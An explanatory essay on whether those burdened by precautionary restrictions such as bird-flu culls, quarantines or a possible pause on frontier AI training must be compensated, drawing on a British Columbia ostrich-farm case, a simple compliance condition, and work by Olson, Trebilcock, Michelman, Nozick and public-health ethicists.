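# Whether people and companies must be compensated to comply with costly precautions against uncertain risks

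## The question, the terms and the choice a restricted party faces

A *precautionary restriction* is a limit that an authority imposes before anyone has established that a threat is real or how large it is. Governments sometimes have to impose such limits, for example when they quarantine travellers who may not be infected, kill flocks that may be healthy, evacuate towns that a storm may miss or ban products that nobody has proved harmful. Some people now want governments to halt the training of advanced AI models on the same reasoning. These restrictions usually give a great many people a little protection while placing a heavy burden on a few. Will those few comply without payment? And are they owed payment even if they would comply without it?

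A Canadian farming case illustrates most of the difficulty. In December 2024 ostriches began to die on a farm at Edgewood, British Columbia, which lost about five percent of its more than 400 birds over three weeks. The owners thought the cause was pseudomonas, an infection the flock had survived in 2020, because the symptoms looked the same. They tried at least two vets, who were unavailable, but did not call the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, the federal body that deals with avian influenza. Somebody else called it anonymously on 28 December. Inspectors swabbed two dead birds on 30 December, the test came back positive the next day, and the agency ordered a cull 41 minutes later, according to Global News' *Tribunal upholds $10K fine for B.C. ostrich farm over failure to report* (2026). The agency also fined the farm $10,000 for failing to report. A tribunal found negligence rather than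 intent, but upheld the fine because an honest mistake was no defence under the legislation, according to Castanet's *$10K fine against Universal Ostrich Farm upheld*.

In the first week, however, the keeper has only a few dead birds and no test result. If she rings the agency, she may be reporting a passing infection, which loses her some time and perhaps alarms her customers, or a disease that will end her business. The restrictions can start before anybody knows which. FarmingUK's *Bird flu suspected at NI poultry farm after 'significant mortality'* (2026) reported that vets restricted a County Tyrone farm in November 2026 after heavy losses, while the laboratory still had the samples. Once a test confirms the disease, officials in England kill every bird on the premises and set a 3 km protection zone and a 10 km surveillance zone around it, as FarmingUK's *Bird flu strikes two more poultry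 farms as nearly 42,000 birds face cull* (2026) reported of two farms later that month. Healthy flocks nearby then come under movement controls too. If the keeper stays quiet, the birds may turn out to have something else, and she will have avoided the restrictions. If they have flu, much of the harm falls on other people's birds and possibly on other people.

So the choice is between a private loss that is near and fairly certain and a harm that is uncertain and would fall mostly on others. The loss is a *concentrated cost*, meaning that it falls heavily on a few identifiable parties while the benefit spreads over many. The *restricted party* is the person, household or company that must bear the restriction. The keeper is one, and so is a waiter who has to stay at home because a customer tested positive. A *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models,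 would be one if a regulator ordered it to stop a training run. A *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI model in its own products or work, would be one if it had to switch the model off.

### Four senses of "needed"

People who disagree about whether payment is "needed" in such cases are often answering different questions, because the word has four senses here. Evidence on one sense may have very little bearing on the others.

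The plainest form of compliance is *adherence*, which means doing what the restriction requires, such as staying home, keeping the birds indoors or stopping the training run. An authority can sometimes get adherence by force, without having to buy anyone's consent. On 6 November 2025, after the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the farm's case, marksmen shot the ostriches over the owners' objections.

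Force works much less well for *disclosure*, which means telling the authority something it could not easily find out, such as that a flock is infected or that a model has a dangerous capability. An inspector who does not know about the sick birds does not know whom to compel. The Canadian agency was lucky to get a tip. In *Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to avian influenza among poultry workers in Nepal*, only four percent of respondents said they had notified the authorities when birds fell sick or died. The study lists several possible reasons, including culling without enough compensation, stigma and not knowing whom to tell, but its data cannot show how much each one matters.

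A government also has to pass the restriction and keep it in place while the people who lose by it sue, lobby and campaign. The ostrich owners fought in court and on social media and lost, but more than ten months passed between the positive test and the cull. A richer or better organised industry might have won, or might have stopped anyone from writing the rule. Payment could be necessary to buy off that opposition even if every member of the industry would have obeyed the rule.

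The last question is whether justice requires compensation. A farm may deserve payment when the state destroys its birds for everyone's benefit, or an owner who failed to report may have given up that claim. The answer does not depend on whether the money changes anyone's behavior. United States law addresses part of this question through the concept of a *taking*, a government seizure or limitation of property that requires just compensation. Courts have to decide which restrictions count as takings.

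### The compliance condition

For adherence and disclosure, some simple arithmetic helps. A party that weighs its own interests, with some allowance for conscience, will comply if

C − k ≤ pL + qF + M

A restricted party compares the cost of complying, minus any compensation it receives, with the cost of refusing, and chooses whichever is lower.

C is the full cost of complying. For a poultry producer, this can include lost animals, culling and quarantine, lost customers and a damaged reputation. *Building trust before the next crisis* lists all of these, along with the wages and jobs that farm workers may lose. C also includes whatever the party could have earned by doing something else, which matters when the producer could still sell the birds.

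The payment, k, affects the party's choice only if the party must comply to receive it, since a payment made either way doesn't change how complying compares with not complying. In Poland, for example, a keeper who fails to notify the veterinary inspectorate can lose the compensation for dead or culled animals and also face a fine or detention, according to Infor.pl's *Ostrzeżenie hodowców zwierząt*, a warning to livestock keepers. *Compensation* here means payment for a loss that the restriction causes. An *indemnity* is compensation under a standing rule, usually for property that an official order destroys or makes unsaleable. The details of such a rule can change k considerably. *Negotiating security and resilience* describes how British poultry farmers went to court over the date on which officials should count the live birds and lost in the Court of Appeal.

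On the other side, p is the chance, as the party sees it, that the threat is real, and L is the party's own loss that compliance would avert. If silence would cost the neighbours a million, L includes none of it. The chance of being caught is q, and F is the penalty. M is the weight of duty and reputation, expressed in money, and the neighbours' losses can enter the calculation only through M.

A study from Vietnam illustrates how these terms apply to farmers. In *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance*, Delabouglise, Antoine‐Moussiaux and colleagues (2015) asked poultry keepers in three provinces what they would do with a flock that was dying fast. The keepers saw four options: treat the birds, destroy them, report them or sell them. Broiler farmers in Hải Dương province said that a sick chicken above a kilogram still fetched between a third and five-sixths of the market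 price, so anyone who reported gave up that sale. Indemnities took from several months to more than a year to arrive, while feed sellers commonly wanted repayment within one production cycle of two to four months. A payment that late is worth much less than its face value to somebody in debt. Many keepers also doubted that the authorities would act on a report. Some gave public health or pollution as a reason to report, and these reasons belong in M.

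Twelve of the focus groups in that study divided 100 points among their likely responses to such a disease. Eleven gave no points to reporting, and the twelfth gave it eight. These were hypothetical answers from a small sample, and in one province the farmers were reluctant to do the exercise with government vets in the room.

In this invented example, complying costs a keeper 5,000. She thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the disease is real, in which case early action would spare her a loss of 10,000, so pL is 1,000. The chance of being caught is 0.3 and the penalty is 4,000, so qF is 1,200. She values duty and reputation at 500. The right side comes to 2,700, so she will comply only if k is at least 2,300, or 46 percent of the cost of complying.

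Raise the chance of being caught to 0.9 and leave everything else alone. Then qF is 3,600, the right side is 5,100, and she complies with no payment at all. Other changes would do the same job:

| What changes, with no payment and all else as in the example | Starting value | Value at which she complies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being caught (q) | 0.3 | 0.875 |
| Penalty (F) | 4,000 | about 11,700 |
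| Duty and reputation (M) | 500 | 2,800 |
| Perceived chance that the threat is real (p) | 0.1 | 0.33 |

Payment, detection, penalty and duty can substitute for one another in influencing behaviour. A model in *Economic epidemiology of avian influenza on smallholder poultry farms* puts fines and compensation on one scale. A farmer who sells a bird illegally can expect the market price minus the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. At one end of the scale, the government seizes birds and pays nothing, which corresponds to an expected fine equal to the market price. At the other, it buys them at market rates and needs no fine. The farmer may have the same incentive to hand over the bird in both cases, but she is poorer if it is seized without payment, so the argument about justice still matters.

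The claim that people will not comply unless you pay them is therefore neither true nor false in general, because compliance depends on how good the inspectors are, among other things. Norway could and did fine people who broke COVID-19 quarantine, but the police made no proactive checks, and *Poor self-reported adherence to COVID-19-related quarantine/isolation requests, Norway, April to July 2020* found low adherence. That fits a small q, though it does not prove that this was the reason. Penalties can also be cancelled, so the F that matters is the fine a party expects to end up paying. The ostrich farm escaped its second $10,000 fine, for breaching quarantine, because the agency first served the notice by email when it should have served it in person, as iNFOnews reported in *Universal Ostrich Farm sees $10,000 fine wiped after CFIA misstep*.

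A restriction is precautionary because the threat is in doubt, and that doubt lowers p. If the keeper in the example decides that there is nothing to worry about, pL drops to zero and the payment she needs rises from 2,300 to 3,300. Many people already believe this before any restriction is imposed. One Cambodian poultry owner in *Role of regulatory capacity in the animal and human health systems* said that almost every chicken in the village died when the season for it came, and that nobody ever reported it. The ostrich owners also had a low p if they sincerely believed their pseudomonas explanation.

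Disclosure is more complicated when the heavy cost follows only from a positive test. A keeper who doubts that her birds have flu then also expects reporting to cost her less, so doubt lowers C as well as p. The keeper who is nearly sure that it is flu has the most to lose by reporting, and she is the one the authority most wants to hear from. A quarantine or a training pause costs the same whether or not the danger was real, so doubt lowers only p and therefore only weakens the reason to comply, unless the parties have a contract whose payout depends on how the threat turns out.

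The condition also treats its terms as fixed, but paying compensation may change them. *Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else will cover the loss. A keeper who expects full payment for a dead flock may spend less on keeping wild birds out of the shed, and the formula leaves this out because it starts only after she finds the dead birds. *Crowding out* happens when an offer of money for an act weakens the sense of duty to do it. In the example, if an offer of payment removed all of M, the keeper would want 2,800 to do what she would otherwise have done for 2,300.

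### Unwilling and unable

All of this assumes that the restricted party can choose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a household has 200 in the bank and no sick pay, and needs 600 for rent and food during ten days of isolation. A fine of 4,000 may make going to work look much worse, but it does not give the household the money it needs to stay home. Raising the fine to 40,000 would only increase a debt that the household already could not pay.

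For such a household, a second test comes before the first. Its money in hand, plus any help that arrives in time, must cover what it has to spend while the restriction lasts. The suitable remedy is *livelihood support*, meaning help that lets people live through a restriction, such as wage replacement, food or care of animals, whether or not it matches their loss. Four hundred on the second day would get the household through the restriction, which a generous indemnity next spring could not do. Unlike k, this support would work even with no conditions attached.

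Surveys from the first months of COVID-19 in Britain suggest that the two problems are easily confused. Imperial College London found that 88 percent of people said they were able and willing to isolate for seven days if a health professional advised it. Only 44 percent said they could work from home, ranging from 60 percent of managers and professionals to 19 percent of manual, semi-skilled and casual workers. Isolating could therefore cost the second group much more in lost income. A later review, *Decision to self-isolate during the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK*, reports that some people could not "afford to isolate", and that fear of losing income also kept people from reporting positive tests. An official looking at the numbers would see that people broke the rules, but not that some lacked the money to follow them.

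### The precautionary principle

The usual justification for acting this early is the *precautionary principle*, roughly "better safe than sorry". It has so many versions that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural. Ahteensuu (2022) sets out the traditional division into weak and strong readings. The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It leaves open how much to do. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It says that precautionary measures *should* be taken where an activity raises threats of harm, and that the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. Druzin, Boute and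 Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply both readings to AI. Under the weak reading a state may restrict AI development without proof of danger, while under the strong one it must act, and developers might have to show that their systems are safe before selling them. Druzin and colleagues concede that this shift in the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support so far. Critics reply that AI brings large and fairly certain benefits, which regulators should not give up for a speculative risk. The version matters for compensation because a developer who must prove safety before going ahead has a weaker claim to have lost something if permission is refused. But neither the Rio nor the Wingspread wording settles who should bear the cost of a precaution that turns out to have been unnecessary.

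There are three main views on whether people and companies must be compensated for complying with costly precautions against uncertain risks. The first is that restrictions fail unless someone compensates those who lose out. The second is that the losers have a claim to compensation even if they would comply without it. The third is that nobody owes or needs to pay compensation, and that paying it can do harm.

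## The view that restrictions fail unless the losers are paid

People who think restrictions fail without payment give three reasons: some losers cannot afford to comply, some can hide information the authority needs, and some are powerful enough to stop the government from adopting the rule. Each reason depends on different facts, so one can hold in cases where the others don't.

### People who cannot afford to comply

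Mark Rothstein and Meghan Talbott of the University of Louisville made the first argument after the 2003 SARS epidemic. In *Encouraging Compliance With Quarantine* (2007), they named lost income and lost jobs among the main obstacles to compliance. Quarantine applies to people who may have caught a disease but are not ill, and a high percentage of them never become infected. In a longer version of the article, *Job Security and Income Replacement for Individuals in Quarantine*, they argued that ten to fourteen days without pay could cause hardship for the millions of Americans who live paycheck to paycheck. They thought many of these people would break quarantine to earn money.

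In their survey of American law as it stood in 2007, existing protections did not cover healthy people who stayed at home as a precaution. Disability discrimination law covered only workers who had an impairment or whose employer wrongly believed they did. Federal medical leave required a serious health condition and was unpaid. Workers' compensation required an injury or illness, and disability insurance required a disability.

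Eight states had passed laws to protect the jobs of people in quarantine, but most applied only if an official or a judge had issued an order. Toronto quarantined about 30,000 people during SARS and needed written orders for 27. Such a law would have protected those 27 but left out nearly everyone who stayed at home because a health official asked. The small number of orders shows that officials rarely resorted to compulsion, but it does not prove that everyone else complied. Rothstein and Talbott proposed job protection modelled on the federal laws for jury service and military duty. It would cover every employer and extend to people who care for someone in quarantine. They also proposed income replacement. The job protection would cost the treasury very little, so the ability argument is only partly an argument for payment.

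Other work from the period also supports this view. DiGiovanni, Bowen and colleagues (2005), in *Quarantine Stressing Voluntary Compliance*, described a one-day exercise in San Diego in which officials planning a home quarantine found residents' lost income particularly hard to deal with. In an American survey, *Employment and Compliance with Pandemic Influenza Mitigation Recommendations*, low-income workers expected serious financial problems after seven to ten days away from work. For an absence of a month, middle-income workers also expected more difficulty than high earners. These were workers' own predictions, and some might have managed better than they expected.

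If the ability argument is right, savings, paid leave and the chance to work from home should predict who breaks a restriction, even among people who take the disease equally seriously. Modest support that arrives in time should increase compliance more than larger fines would, including for a family whose savings are a few animals. But the argument barely applies to a company with plenty of cash, which can afford to comply and may prefer not to.

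### A tax on honesty

The second argument applies to rich and poor alike. When the authority depends on people to come forward, those who do are sure to bear any uncompensated loss, while those who hide may escape it. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, made this point about quarantine and called for partial compensation. People who may need quarantining know best whether they meet the criteria, so paying them makes them less likely to hide.

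Whether partial compensation is enough depends on who receives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quarantine costs a traveller 1,000 and that contact tracers will find 40 percent of exposed travellers without their help. A traveller who comes forward loses 1,000, while one who stays quiet loses 400 on average, a difference of 600. If the state pays 500 to everyone in quarantine, whether or not they came forward, those losses fall to 500 and 200. Hiding is still better for the traveller, and only full payment would close the gap. If the state pays only those who come forward, 600 is enough. A rule that denies compensation to people who fail to report, like the Polish one for livestock keepers, can therefore get people to report for less money.

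Money cannot remove every reason for hiding, and it is not much use to people who expect contact with officials to get them deported. Rothstein and Coughlin (2019), in *Ensuring Compliance With Quarantine by Undocumented Immigrants and Other Vulnerable Groups*, pointed out that some people avoid quarantine because dealing with officials could endanger them legally or personally as well as economically.

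If the information argument is right, payment should affect whether people report a problem more than whether they obey once the authority knows about it. The effect on reporting should be largest where inspectors are weakest, and small where a laboratory or an inspector would have found the problem within days anyway. Reports should also fall when payment is late, small or doubtful.

### Losers who can block the rule

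The classic source for the political argument is *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson disputed many social scientists' assumption that people with a common interest would act together to pursue it. He argued that in a large group each person gets the benefit whether or not she helps to win it, and her own contribution makes no noticeable difference. A rational, self-interested person therefore leaves the work to others, unless somebody compels her or offers her a separate reward for joining in. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make lobbying worthwhile even if nobody else contributes. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members.

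American tax filing, though unrelated to precaution, shows how a policy's losers can have more reason to lobby than its beneficiaries. According to *Buy-in for Buyouts* (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 2023), automatic filing would save an estimated $2 billion a year in taxpayers' and officials' time, and the tax preparation industry spends more than $30 million a year lobbying against it. With over 100 million filers, the saving comes to less than $20 each, and few people will write to Congress over that amount. People have even less reason to campaign for a precaution such as a quarantine, because nobody can identify whom it saved.

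Olson put a limit on his own argument. Single industries win tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole is a large and badly organised group, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation or social welfare laws. Later experiments also raise doubts about how much group size matters. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) asked groups of up to 100 people to contribute to a shared good in the laboratory. Large groups did as well as small ones even when each contribution hardly mattered, though even the largest were far smaller than a nation of egg buyers.

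If the losers can block a rule, the government can try to buy their consent. In *Dealing with Losers* (2014), Michael Trebilcock, a law professor at the University of Toronto, compares direct compensation with *grandfathering*, which exempts people who already own or do the thing in question, and with phasing in or postponing a rule. His opening case, in the excerpt published by Policy Options, is Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. The Act provided £20 million for plantation owners, almost 40 percent of the British budget. At first it freed only children under six and made everyone else "apprentices", to be freed in two stages, in 1838 and 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because the bill had to pass the House of Lords, where plantation owners were strong. The enslaved people received none of the money. It is hard to think of a less just payment,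 but on Trebilcock's account the Act could not have passed without it.

Precautionary restrictions often rule out the cheaper tools on his list. A government cannot exempt existing birds from a cull the way it can exempt existing cars from a new fuel standard, and phasing in a quarantine would defeat its purpose. Governments therefore have to rely more on compensation.

Paying the losers has worked in some disputes. After its 1988 free trade agreement with the United States, Canada removed protection for its wine growers and paid them $8,100 an acre to pull out poor vines. Arel-Bundock and Pelc report that more than 70 percent of British Columbia's vineyards accepted. But the legislature also has to approve the payment. A 1985 plan to replace American farm supports with transition payments failed because Republicans thought its estimated cost of $51 billion over three years was too high.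 The existing programme then cost $25.8 billion in the first year alone.

Some people object for reasons other than money. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner (2024) showed nearly 600 Bostonians pictures of their own neighbourhoods with new housing added. Offering compensation raised support for market-rate housing but not for affordable housing. The researchers suggest that people judge affordable housing more by what it stands for.

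If the political argument is right, legislators will drop, weaken or repeal unpaid rules when the losers are few, rich and well organised, and will find it easier to impose them on scattered losers. The political and ability arguments therefore support different priorities for compensation. The waiter who cannot afford to stay home has the strongest practical need for help, but he has no trade association, so a government that pays only to get its rules passed would pay him last.

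### Promises that nobody has to keep

If the winners gain more from a rule than the losers lose, they could in principle compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The losers often resist anyway, and one explanation is the *commitment problem*. The government promises to pay them after they comply, but by then they have given up whatever forced the government to bargain.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, model this with a monopolist who also controls the government. A rival has a better technology, which the monopolist can block. If he lets the rival in and stays in power, he can compensate himself by taxing the rival's sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his monopoly earns 10, taxing the rival would bring in 15, and holding power is worth another 20. If his power is safe, he gets 30 by blocking and 35 by letting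 the rival in, so he lets it in. Now suppose the new industry would leave him only an even chance of keeping power, and nothing if he loses it. Letting the rival in is then worth 17.5 on average, so he will block it unless blocking costs more than 12.5. The rival could promise to pay him whatever happens, but he could not enforce the promise after losing power.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and the Russian empire had 501. Landowners stood to lose from industry in both countries, but British landowners expected to keep their political power and did not resist, while the Russian elite feared that industry would bring political change. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative. They also say that people who stood to lose only money have seldom blocked a major economic change, and that the Luddites,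 the weavers who fought mechanisation, failed. If they are right, Olson's small groups are less able to block change than they appear, and the hardest party to buy out is one that has power and expects the restriction to take it away. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), they add that elites rarely block change when they face strong competition or are very secure, so elites in between do most of the blocking.

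A second model starts with voters who do not know whether they will lose. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, give an example that works out as follows for 100 voters. Forty people know that a reform will bring them $200 each. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain $200 and 40 will lose $200, but nobody knows which of them will gain. Each of the 60 therefore faces an average loss of about $67 and votes against the reform. It fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it.

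If the 60 winners paid about $133 each, they could fully cover the losers' $8,000 in losses and still keep about $67 each. But once the reform has passed, everybody knows who won, and the winners can vote to cancel the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik raise this possibility, and voters who foresee it have good reason to reject the offer of compensation.

Voters seem willing to go back on such deals. Arel-Bundock and Pelc asked Americans about buying out the coal and tax preparation industries, and then about cancelling the compensation once the reform was in place. In both cases, a majority did not oppose cancelling it. The reform's strongest supporters were the most willing to end the payments, so the voters who would pass a buyout may not honour it. The questions were hypothetical, but an industry might reasonably consider the answers when deciding whether to trust a government.

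Many precautions have this commitment problem in an acute form. Once a keeper's birds have been culled, she cannot withdraw her cooperation, and if the threat turns out to be nothing, taxpayers may question why they should pay her. A government can reduce the problem by paying on the day of the cull, or by writing the sum into the law that imposes the restriction, as Parliament did in 1833. *Is there an Alternative to Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (2017), on help for workers who lose from free trade, likewise recommends more binding commitments of the kind other countries have made. If the commitment problem matters, losers should prefer a smaller immediate payment to a larger one later, and governments that have paid promptly in the past should meet less resistance.

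### Costly rules that hold without payment

Governments regularly impose expensive rules without compensating anyone, which is the obvious objection to this view. Trebilcock concedes much of this in *The political economy of policy transitions*, writing that environmental, health and safety regulation has grown dramatically since the 1980s, often over the opposition of concentrated interests. He credits political leaders who combine help for the losers with an appeal to citizens' values, which is a weaker claim than saying that rules fail without compensation.

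Those who hold the stronger view reply that the rules that survive without compensation are special cases. Some have few losers, or losers too weak to fight. Others are easy to enforce, because an inspector can test a car or visit a factory. In many cases the companies pass the cost on. If a safety standard adds $300 to the cost of every car, all the makers can raise their prices, which spreads the cost over millions of buyers. A farm under a local quarantine cannot raise its prices, because farms outside the zone are still selling eggs at the old price. A rule can also create supporters. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's model, notes that people move into the activities that a reform favours and then vote to keep it.

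The points about costs and enforcement are good, and the compliance condition already implies the one about enforcement. The point about "few losers" is less clear, since on Olson's theory few losers should be *better* at blocking a rule. The reply works only if "few" means few and powerless, and anyone who decides which losers were powerless after seeing which rules survived can explain any result. The view is testable if its holders say beforehand where a restriction without compensation should fail. It should fail where the losers cannot afford to comply, cannot pass the cost on, and can either hide the problem or block the rule. A small poultry farm cannot afford to comply and can hide the problem, so failure there should show up as unreported birds. A large carmaker may have enough power to block the rule, in which case failure should show up as a weaker law.

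## The view that compensation is owed even when people would obey without it

The poultry keeper in the earlier example complied without payment once her chance of being caught rose to 0.9. Complying still cost her 5,000, mostly to protect other people's birds. Some people think the government owes her compensation for that, whether or not the money would have changed what she did.

People can accept a restriction and still object to paying for it. *Reciprocity, Fairness and the Financial Burden of Undertaking COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine* looked at Australians who had to pay for their own supervised quarantine when they came home. They generally agreed that the country needed the quarantine, but many felt it was not necessarily fair to charge them for it.

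### Michelman's three quantities

In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the Harvard law professor Frank Michelman asked why governments pay for some of the losses they cause and not for others. He found the courts' answers odd. A government that widened a road and took a foot of unused frontage would very likely have to pay for it, but it might owe nothing if the same work diverted traffic and ruined a shop. Michelman looked for a better rule, first in terms of utility and then in terms of fairness.

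The utility rule uses three quantities. *Efficiency gains* are a measure's benefits minus its losses, where the benefits are the most that the gainers would pay to get the measure and the losses are the least that the losers would accept to agree to it. *Settlement costs* are the time, effort and resources needed to settle the losers' compensation claims and any other claims that officials could not easily distinguish from them. *Demoralization costs* arise when losers go uncompensated, and include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers and the production lost because these people, and others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.

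A government that goes ahead with a measure bears settlement costs if it pays compensation and demoralization costs if it doesn't. It should therefore pay compensation only when the demoralization costs exceed the settlement costs. If the efficiency gains exceed neither cost, it should drop the measure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials are considering killing ten healthy flocks near a suspected outbreak. They see a 20 percent chance of an epidemic that would cost other farmers 5 million. The cull would prevent it, so the cull is worth 1 million to those farmers. The flocks' owners would want 600,000 to agree, which leaves efficiency gains of 400,000. Refusing to pay them would cost 250,000 in demoralization, mostly because farmers elsewhere would put off building new sheds. Valuing the birds and settling the claims would cost 100,000. The government should therefore cull and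 pay. The 600,000 is not a settlement cost, because it only moves money from taxpayers to the owners.

| Case | Efficiency gains | Demoralization costs | Settlement costs | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cull as described | 400,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 | Cull and pay, for a net gain of 300,000 |
| Claims are hard to check | 400,000 | 250,000 | 320,000 | Cull without paying, for a net gain of 150,000 |
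| Chance of an epidemic is only 13.6 percent | 80,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 | Do not cull |

Nobody can estimate demoralization costs with much confidence. Michelman thought it useless to ask the claimants, who probably would not know the answer and would have reason not to give it truthfully. To explain why an uncompensated loss imposed by a government should discourage people more than a loss from an earthquake, he argued that people can insure themselves against chance, whereas a majority that has exploited them once may deliberately do it again. He did not claim to have shown that people think this way.

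This part of Michelman's argument still depends on behaviour, but the concern is that people may invest less in future, not that they may disobey. A government that could keep its treatment of one small victim quiet would have little demoralization to worry about. Michelman saw this problem and gave the example of conservation officials who close a wilderness area, first to aircraft and then to vehicles. The owner of a small hunting and fishing camp there has to shut it because nobody can reach it. Few people will hear about the case, so an official who counts only utility might refuse to pay. Michelman thought fairness clearly required payment.

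### Whether the loser could accept the practice

Michelman borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls in his account of fairness. Rawls held that social arrangements are just if people would agree to their principles without knowing which position they would end up in. Under Michelman's test, not paying is fair if the loser ought to be able to see that a consistent practice of not paying in such cases exposes people like him to less risk in the long run than a practice of paying would. A government that pays too readily will make everyone poorer, because the cost of settling claims will stop it from doing useful things, but if it pays too rarely, anyone may suffer a heavy loss that nobody shares.

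A poultry keeper who applied the test to culls would probably want the government to compensate her. She faces a small chance of losing her whole business, officials can count the birds, and a modest tax or levy would cover the claims. The same keeper could accept a ban on large weddings during an epidemic without compensation. The ban would be a small burden for most people, she and her neighbours would each be restricted for the other's benefit, and processing a million small claims would be far too expensive. A caterer who depends on weddings for income would have more reason to object.

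### Reciprocity in public health

Writers on public health ethics reach a similar conclusion through *reciprocity*, the principle that society owes support to people who bear a burden for others' protection. Ross Upshur, a Toronto physician and bioethicist, made it one of his four principles for public health in 2002. NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016), a Canadian guide to his article, has officials ask whether a measure imposes duties or burdens on particular people and, if so, whether those people will get help or compensation. Help might mean bringing food to a quarantined household so that its members can stay home. Compensation covers what Upshur called the "sacrifice of income or time" (quoted in a summary by INSPQ, Quebec's public health institute).

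In *A general approach to compensation for losses incurred due to public health interventions* (2020), Søren Holm, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, separates the ethical reasons for compensation from the practical argument that people comply better when it costs them less. He starts from the duty not to harm people. The duty to protect the public can outweigh it, and then the state may quarantine someone who has done nothing wrong. But the state still has a duty to make good the harm. The need to protect the public is a much weaker reason for neglecting this second duty, because a compensation scheme does not usually get in the way of a quarantine. A government could still object that it lacks the money or that the person was responsible for the loss, and Holm thinks both objections need an answer.

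The principle of reciprocity is popular but vague. *Reciprocity and Ethical Tuberculosis Treatment and Control*, which defends it, says that most accounts do not clearly define it or explain how it should contribute to decisions. It is also hard to apply when nearly everyone is under some restriction. *Public health ethics*, a critique of pandemic policy, supports payments for people in quarantine because the rules help others and usually leave those who follow them worse off. It also notes that healthy children and young adults gave up a great deal over long periods for people at higher risk from COVID-19. If reciprocity applies to them too, they are owed an enormous amount, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

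### Threats that were never there

Most people in a quarantine turn out not to have the disease. They have more cause for complaint than anyone, because they gave something up and protected nobody by doing so. Their claim to compensation therefore cannot rest on reciprocity in the literal sense of returning good for good, since society would then owe them nothing.

*Data Sharing During Pandemics* quotes a definition by Silva, Dawson and Upshur that avoids this result. It requires only that the person's action *aims* to contribute to the public good and involves burdens, costs or risks for her. But this definition leaves out people who comply only under force. The British Columbia ostrich owners were not aiming to contribute to the public good when marksmen shot their birds. If Canada owed them anything, it was for the harm it did them, as in Holm's argument, and not in return for a sacrifice.

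*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) deals with uncertainty more directly. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who wanted very little government, asked what people owe to someone whom they forbid to do something that only *might* harm them. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Nobody can tell in advance which drivers will turn out harmless, but, Nozick asked, "why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" He argued that people who gain security from the ban must make up for the disadvantage it causes the driver, for instance by paying for taxis. Compensation is owed however things turn out, so a quarantined traveller would be entitled to it whether or not she proved to be infected.

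Michelman gives a separate reason why doubt about a measure can strengthen a claim to compensation. When a measure may not be worth its cost, paying the losers gives some assurance that the government believes in it and is not just shifting losses onto them. In the cull example, the expected benefit of the cull is less than the value of the birds if the chance of an epidemic is below 12 percent. A government that must pay the owners 600,000 has good reason to check its estimate of that chance.

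This argument depends on doubt about whether the *precaution* is worthwhile, not about whether the threat is real. If the same cull could prevent a loss of 500 million, a 1 percent chance of an epidemic would easily justify it. Michelman's point about doubtful measures would then not help the owners, even though the threat would be very uncertain. They would have to rely on the size of their loss or on Nozick's argument.

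### Bystanders, unlucky sources and profiting risk creators

The people who bear the losses discussed so far have mostly been blameless, but the claim to compensation looks different when the danger comes from the restricted party's own activity. A *bystander* is someone like a healthy person who has been near an infected one. An *unlucky source* is someone like a farmer whose flock catches bird flu. A *profiting risk creator* earns money from the activity that endangers others, as the maker of a hazardous product does.

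The bystander has the strongest claim to compensation, because she did nothing unusual and loses her wages for other people's safety. Michelman, Nozick and the reciprocity writers would all say the public should help her, though they might disagree about how much.

People who profit from creating a risk have the weakest claim to compensation. Nozick thought it obvious that if he stopped a man from playing Russian roulette on him, he would owe the man nothing. He also thought that people living near a factory need not compensate its owner for banning an efficient but very risky process, even one that might have turned out harmless. Michelman compared some of these cases to theft. Someone who opens a brickworks beside a quiet row of houses takes some of the residents' comfort for his own profit, and a government that closes it is only making him return what he took.

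An owner who makes a profit can still have a claim, however. Michelman's main example of injustice is another brickmaker, who set up far from any neighbours. Los Angeles later expanded to surround his land and banned brickmaking there, which cut the land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. The courts did not require the city to compensate him. Michelman thought this was outrageous, because the brickmaker had harmed nobody when he invested and had no reason to expect the ban. By contrast, someone who buys scenic land by a highway while the public is debating a ban on building there has a weak claim if the ban passes, since the price should already have reflected the risk. American courts later added a similar concern with investors' expectations to the law of takings.

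By this reasoning, a company that sold a chemical for decades before anyone suspected it was harmful has a better claim to compensation than one that started selling it after the first warnings. A frontier developer that starts a training run while legislators are debating a pause looks more like the buyer of the scenic land than like the brickmaker. But governments could abuse this argument by warning everyone about everything. Michelman urged care with it, and mentioned an official who spent a decade discouraging people from building along a planned highway route without offering to buy their land or pay for its loss in value.

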